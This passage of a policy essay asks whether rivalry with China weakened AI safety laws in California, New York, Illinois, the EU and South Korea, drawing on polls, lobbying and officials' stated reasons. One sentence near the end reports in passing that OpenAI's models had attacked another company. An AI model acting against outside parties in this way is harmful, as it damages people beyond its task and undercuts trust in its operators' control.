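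Research on labor rights suggests that both effects can operate at once. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong labor laws tended to have stronger laws, as Vogel's theory would predict, but the link to their actual treatment of workers was weaker. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) examined 135 countries over nearly the same period and found that governments weakened labor standards when other governments did. This competition was clearer in enforcement than in the text of the laws.

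If AI follows the same pattern, governments could pass strict laws and then compete by enforcing them lightly. South Korea's grace period and the lack of any known penalty under SB 53 are consistent with this, but both are also normal for new laws.

The older findings apply only partly to AI. When a factory moves abroad, researchers can count the factories and jobs lost, but in AI the fear is of losing military and economic power to a rival. Nobody thought the first country to make cheaper steel would permanently dominate all the others. Vogel's theory also works better for rules about products than for rules about how companies make them, because a government can block imports of cars that pollute too much. SB 53's requirement for summaries of internal risk is the second kind of rule, since it covers models that the company may never sell.

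### What voters wanted

If voter support explains why the rules passed, that support should hold up when pollsters mention that rules might slow AI development. In a nationally representative Gallup survey in 2025, adults were asked to choose between keeping safety and data security rules for AI, even if that meant slower development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules.

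Other pollsters mentioned China in their questions. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This wording favors regulation, because few people object to care and the question did not specify its drawbacks.

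In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they supported stricter AI rules that might mean losing the American lead to China. A majority did, and more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. One question described some leaders who wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors" and some officials who feared the security risks of releasing advanced models without review. In response, 69% preferred more safety review and 19% preferred to focus on AI's opportunities. Support for developing safety standards with other countries was lower, at 55% to 26%. That question included the objection that China would continue "without restrictions",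 but it also mentioned possible foreign influence over American companies, so the difference in support can't be attributed to the mention of China alone.

The same public wants the United States to lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June, found milder support. In that survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the country to lead, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Three times as many thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Many voters apparently fear that their country is behind but still do not want to drop the rules.

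Poll wording matters most on the question of who should regulate. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, commissioned a poll of 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 that included questions about China and the burden of differing state laws. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% preferred "a single national development policy" to 50 state ones, and 75% did when asked again near the end. But the wording left open how strict the national policy would be, so someone who wanted tough federal rules would have picked it too.

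The AI Policy Institute's June poll included a middle option, letting states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the poll, found that 50% of respondents chose this option, while 20% would let states set their own rules and only 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

Public opinion helps explain why Congress has not overridden the state laws, and why so few legislators voted against SB 315 in Illinois. It can't explain why some governments acted and others did not, because voters nationwide held largely the same view and Congress still passed no frontier law. The state laws also gave voters only part of what they wanted. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported mandatory disclosure of safety tests, which is close to what the states require. But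 80% also wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system, and none of the three state laws gives officials that power. All these polls are American, so they can't explain the laws in Europe or South Korea.

### How the companies changed their minds

Most of the industry did not want SB 53, the first of these laws. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. TechNet and two other trade groups opposed it unless it was amended, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic supported it. The committee warned that some of these positions might predate the latest amendments.

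The campaign in New York was more public. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the American Innovators Network, an industry group, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in the state in 2025. Its Google ads against the act cost almost $60,000 and were seen more than 6 million times. After Hochul signed the act with the promised cuts, OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favor of it and asked for a federal law.

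In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still backing competing bills in Illinois, according to Munis (2026) in Fortune. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Both companies then supported SB 315. OpenAI called it one of the country's strongest frontier safety laws, and on the day the Illinois House passed it, the company published a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer had told an Illinois committee in April that such laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel".

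TechNet was less supportive of the Illinois bill. Its representative objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgments without national standards, a problem Illinois still has.

SB 53 helps explain the change. A company that already has to publish a framework in California loses little if New York requires the same one, but it would lose more if New York required something different. CSIS describes this as a possible "lock-in effect", in which California's final text became the benchmark for other states. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from adding their own rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes of the Illinois act, so companies gained some uniformity in return. They may also have hoped that Congress would adopt the same modest text and override the rest.

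Company preferences therefore explain Illinois's law much better than California's, which gained most of its company support after it passed. The same happened with the EU's code, and Meta's refusal to sign it shows that not every company has changed its mind.

Election spending also suggests that parts of the AI industry still see these laws as a threat. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million, planned to spend millions opposing Bores's run for Congress because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, according to AllMind's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta set up its own political committees in 2025. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI rules.

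The donors spent millions of dollars punishing the sponsor of a law that costs a company a few hundred thousand a year. They were probably more worried about the next laws, and wanted legislators elsewhere to hesitate before writing them.

### Who feels responsible for the race

A president who regulates AI can expect voters to blame the White House if China then pulls ahead, while a governor can leave competition with China to the federal government. If this explains the pattern, federal officials should talk about China more than state officials do, and states and middle powers should regulate more than the two main rivals.

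The first prediction holds up well. Trump, Vance, Cruz and Sacks all cited the race as a reason not to regulate, while SB 53's findings do not mention a foreign rival. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he blamed Congress and the president for leaving the job to the states, saying many of them were "captive to special interests". Lobbying is an alternative explanation for Washington's inaction, because lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on one Congress more easily than on 50 legislatures.

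An economic version of the argument is weaker. If American developers fell behind, a single state would bear only part of the national loss, so its c in the two-country example would be small. But it would also get only part of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. If the loss and the benefit shrink in proportion, a state has no more reason to regulate than the country does. A state's greater willingness to regulate has to come from politics, or from a belief that one state's rules are too minor to affect the race.

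The prediction about middle powers is mostly wrong. Japan, Britain and Canada are much less responsible for the rivalry than the United States, and none of them passed a binding law on frontier models. South Korea did, despite its own ambitions in AI. China, one of the two main rivals, kept its binding rules and added to them.

Responsibility for national security can also make a government want more control over AI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered, for the first time under Trump, a government review of such models before release. It settled for a voluntary process in June. The administration had used security concerns to argue against regulation, but the same concerns had created pressure for oversight.

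### The explanations against the cases

In the table, "fits" means a case turned out as the explanation predicts. In the last three rows, governments loosened their rules or passed none.

| Case | Low cost | Large market | Voters | Company support | Less responsibility for the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | Fails | Fits |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | Fails | Fits |
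| Illinois's SB 315 | Partly fits | Fits | Partly fits | Fits | Fits |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Fits | Fits | Cannot be tested | Fails | Partly fits |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Fits | Fails | Cannot be tested | Fails | Partly fits |
| California's second chatbot law | Fails | Fits | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested |
| EU delay of high-risk rules | Fits | Fails | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested | Fails |
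| US revocation of reports on large models | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cannot be tested | Fits |
| No binding frontier law in Japan, Britain or Canada | Fails | Partly fits | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested | Fails |

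## Did rivalry make the rules that passed weaker?

Rivalry probably weakened the rules somewhat in Europe and South Korea, where officials wanted their companies to catch up. There is little sign that it weakened New York's. Two members of Congress warned about China before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, but he did not give China as a reason.

Someone who thinks rivalry loosens AI safety rules can accept every tightening since 2024 and still argue as follows:

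1. Governments cut these rules back, before or after passing them.
2. They did so because they feared losing ground to rival states.
3. So rivalry loosened the rules, even though the amount of law grew.

The rules that passed did end up weaker. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a milder law, New York rewrote its RAISE Act, and the drafters of the EU's code softened parts of it. The EU also postponed its high-risk duties, and South Korea combined small fines with a grace period. The most direct evidence of whether rivalry was the motive is what the decision-makers wrote or said at the time.

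### The veto of SB 1047

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to SB 1047's threshold, which was based on the cost and computing power of a model's training. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was still writing its guidance.

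He wrote that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that the bill might curtail innovation, but he named no foreign country. He treated national security as a reason to regulate AI, and disagreed with people who said California had no role in it.

Newsom had spoken more bluntly twelve days earlier at a Salesforce conference. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He worried that signing the wrong bills over a few years could do lasting damage to the state's competitiveness. That concern is about ordinary competition for investment, which California could lose to Texas as easily as to China.

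Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in the House of Representatives, did name China in a letter that August to the speaker of the State Assembly, copied to Newsom. They said the American lead over China was "by no means guaranteed" and urged great care to avoid damaging innovation. But this comes near the end of a long letter about other problems. They thought that tests and standards for AI were too immature to support such a law, that it would entrench the largest companies, and that open-source developers would move elsewhere. They also wanted Congress to handle the subject.

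Four days earlier, the two had joined six colleagues in a letter to Newsom. The letter cited immature methods and "unnecessary risks for California's economy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Two trade groups also told Newsom that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security" (SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024)).

Newsom had therefore been presented with the argument about rivalry but left it out of his explanation for the veto, though he may still have believed it. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thinks the official reason was false and that Newsom did what he believed would help his presidential ambitions.

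Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later gives this suspicion some support. The law uses the same computing threshold he had criticized and places most of its duties only on companies with high revenue. It dropped SB 1047's audits, duty of care and large penalties, so the cost to companies probably mattered more to him than the threshold did. Worry about China is a less convincing hidden motive. A governor worried mainly about China would have had more reason for caution in 2025 than in 2024, because DeepSeek alarmed Washington between the veto and the new law, although SB 53 also required much less of developers.

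### New York's rewrite

Governor Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act by proposing to replace it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). In her approval message, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and called the agreed changes "clarifications". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the message and describes how hard she pressed for lower penalties. The message can't be the whole explanation, because the changes included a 90% cut in the maximum fine, which is not a clarification.

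The rest of the weakening seems to have come from lobbying and a wish to match California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists won changes by arguing for uniform state laws. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), mentions that large technology firms spent millions of dollars on lobbying.

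One of the cuts helped Chinese developers. According to City & State New York, the original test, based on computing costs, would have covered companies in countries such as China, where developers generally have lower revenue. If Hochul had feared Chinese competition, she would hardly have wanted a revenue test that exempts many Chinese developers from most of the law but still covers the richest American ones.

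The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the legislature's reasons in ten findings, none of which names a foreign rival. The first is that New York is leading the world in AI innovation, a claim California's legislature had already made about California.

Hochul also signed the act despite President Trump's order against state AI laws. She wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

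### The EU's code and its postponed duties

The EU's code of practice has no equivalent of a veto message explaining why it changed, because independent experts wrote it in several drafts and nobody had to justify each change in public. It was weakened most clearly on discrimination. The second draft, from December 2024, would have required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, made this optional. The final code requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four dangers they must examine for every model.

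The chairs of the drafting groups presented the third draft as more streamlined, and they also wanted simpler compliance for smaller developers. Neither reason involves a foreign rival. But they don't fully explain why the draft dropped the duty to assess discrimination, since a shorter text could still have kept it.

The memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains the postponement of the high-risk duties. It begins with the aim of strengthening the EU's competitiveness and then gives practical reasons. Member states had been slow to appoint authorities and bodies to assess products, and companies still lacked technical standards and guidance. The Commission feared that these delays would raise costs and slow innovation. It also extended some of the concessions for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown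 that category.

The standards really were late, and the EU postponed the duties that depended on them while leaving the frontier rules alone. But missing standards don't explain the whole Omnibus. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the Commission's estimates of what its proposal would save companies each year:

| Proposed change | Estimated annual saving |
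|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Postponing the high-risk duties | €68 million to €204 million |
| Extending concessions to small mid-caps | €2.5 million |

The change to staff training, which did not depend on technical standards, would have accounted for more than half of the maximum total of €429.5 million. In the final regulation, the European Union justified that change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies. Competitiveness and cost therefore had a separate influence.

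Whether this amounts to rivalry depends on what officials meant by competitiveness. Niestadt traces the Omnibus partly to a report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, which warned that heavy regulation could hold back EU companies "compared to other blocs". In October 2025 the leaders of the member states also called for simpler laws to keep the EU competitive. If officials lighten rules because companies elsewhere have fewer of them, they are taking part in at least a mild race to the bottom.

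But they feared losing business and growth, and said little about a hostile power gaining military superiority. Economic fears put the most pressure on rules that burden many ordinary companies. This fits the EU's decision to postpone duties for recruitment software but keep those for frontier models.

### American pressure on the EU

The United States gave the EU another reason to loosen its rules. According to Abiri, the Trump administration pressed its allies to deregulate too. In spring 2025, the US mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission objecting to the code of practice. That August, the US and the EU promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and a few days later Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

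In November, five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that lower tariffs on steel and aluminum would depend on changes to digital rules. Much of this dispute concerned the EU's laws on online platforms and competition rather than the AI Act. The Commission insisted that its rules were not up for negotiation in trade talks. But its officials had reportedly discussed changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration before proposing the Omnibus, so the administration plausibly had some influence on the proposal.

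This kind of pressure differs from a race to the bottom, in which the EU would loosen its rules because American ones were laxer and its own companies were losing ground. Here the EU would loosen them to avoid a tariff, and it might do so even if it had no AI companies. The American government was also protecting its companies' sales to an ally, which would have been in its interest even without China. But Trump's officials see foreign markets as part of winning the AI race, so a defender of the claim could reasonably count this pressure as an indirect effect of rivalry.

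American pressure does not seem to have been decisive, because the frontier rules were not the ones weakened most. They apply mainly to American companies, and the US mission had objected to the code by name, but the Commission still published the code that July and began enforcing the underlying rules on schedule in August 2026. The Omnibus gave its largest concessions to employers, banks and manufacturers, many of them European.

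### South Korea's fines and grace period

The small maximum fine in South Korea's AI Basic Act is hard to count as a cutback, because it may never have been higher. The grace period is a better example. The Ministry of Science and ICT presented it as time for companies to prepare. That is a common reason for phasing in a new law, and it was believable here because companies were still asking what counted as high-impact AI.

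Competitiveness was also part of the government's thinking. It is one of the act's stated purposes, and the government wants Korea to be among the top three AI powers. By aiming for third place, Korea more or less accepts that the United States and China will stay ahead. Its competitors are then countries more like Britain, France and Japan, and neither Britain nor Japan has a comparable law. A mild race to the bottom among middle powers is therefore possible, even if the ministry never described its grace period that way.

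### What the decision-makers named

| Cutback and explanation | China or another rival | Competitiveness or innovation | Unclear drafting | Missing standards or evidence | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto: Newsom's message | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act amendment: Hochul's message, as quoted, and the findings | No | Yes, in the findings | Yes | No | No |
| EU code: the chairs' account of the third draft | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
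| EU high-risk delay: the Commission's memorandum | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Korean grace period: the ministry's explanation and the act's purpose | No | Yes | No | No | Companies in general |

China appears in none of the five explanations. Competitiveness or innovation appears in four, although New York's findings praise innovation without giving it as a reason to weaken the act. The letter that did name China came from two members of Congress who had no vote on the bill. The second premise has little support here if it means fear of rival powers, but more if it means fear of falling behind economically, which was an influence in Brussels and probably in Seoul.

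Federal officials have been much more open about rivalry. Trump cited American dominance when he replaced Biden's order, and competitiveness when he withdrew the first draft of his 2026 order on testing models. The second premise is largely true of the White House, but the White House wrote none of the five sets of rules above.

### What official reasons can hide

Officials' stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives, and at least two of these five look incomplete. Newsom criticized a threshold that he later accepted, and Hochul called a large cut in penalties a clarification. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) described how Newsom went back and forth over SB 1047 and noted the criticism that he sides too often with Meta, Google and other powerful companies.

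Still, even if Newsom wanted to hide a favor to industry, he had little reason to hide a fear of China. National security would have been a more flattering excuse than a technical complaint, and Lofgren, Eshoo and the trade groups had already offered it to him. His silence about China doesn't prove that it had no influence on him, but it makes it less likely that China was the deciding factor.

Not every mention of China should be taken at face value. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state AI rules could undermine national security. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. China had not become a weaker competitor in those 17 months, but OpenAI's models had attacked another company and its political position had changed. Companies can cite rivalry only when it suits them, and legislators who repeat the argument may be using it against a bill they oppose for other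 reasons.

More seriously, this method can find only cuts to an existing text. Legislators who expect colleagues to bring up China may leave a strict duty out of the first draft, and then nobody has to explain its removal. Japan's AI law, which has no penalties, may be an example. The five explanations could therefore understate the effect of rivalry, even if all were sincere.

### Rules that became stricter along the way

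Lawmakers also reversed some of the cuts. California dropped independent audits from SB 53 in September 2025, and Illinois passed an audit requirement less than nine months later. Hochul first proposed giving developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but New York's legislators got the limit back down to 72 hours. They also won an oversight office with broader authority than California's and a requirement that developers describe their safety measures "in detail". Assembly member Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, said this proved that AI safety rules could go further than SB 53.

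California's governor vetoed one strict chatbot bill in 2025 and signed another in 2026. The European Commission proposed giving existing AI systems six extra months before they had to mark the content they generate. The technology trade group CCIA Europe asked for a year, and the final law allowed four months. The Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to train their staff in AI, but lawmakers kept a weaker version of that duty and added the ban on nudification apps.

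None of this refutes the claim that the rules are weaker than they would have been without rivalry. In the earlier example, a government valued a rule of strictness s at 4s − s², and rivalry subtracted 1 for every unit of s. The government chose 1.5, but would have chosen 2 without rivalry. Suppose a serious incident then makes safety more valuable, raising the 4 to 6, while rivalry intensifies and subtracts 2 per unit. The net value is now 6s − s² − 2s, so the government chooses 2, but without rivalry it would have chosen 3. Rivalry now lowers strictness by 1 instead of 0.5, although someone reading only the statutes would see just the increase from 1.5 to 2.
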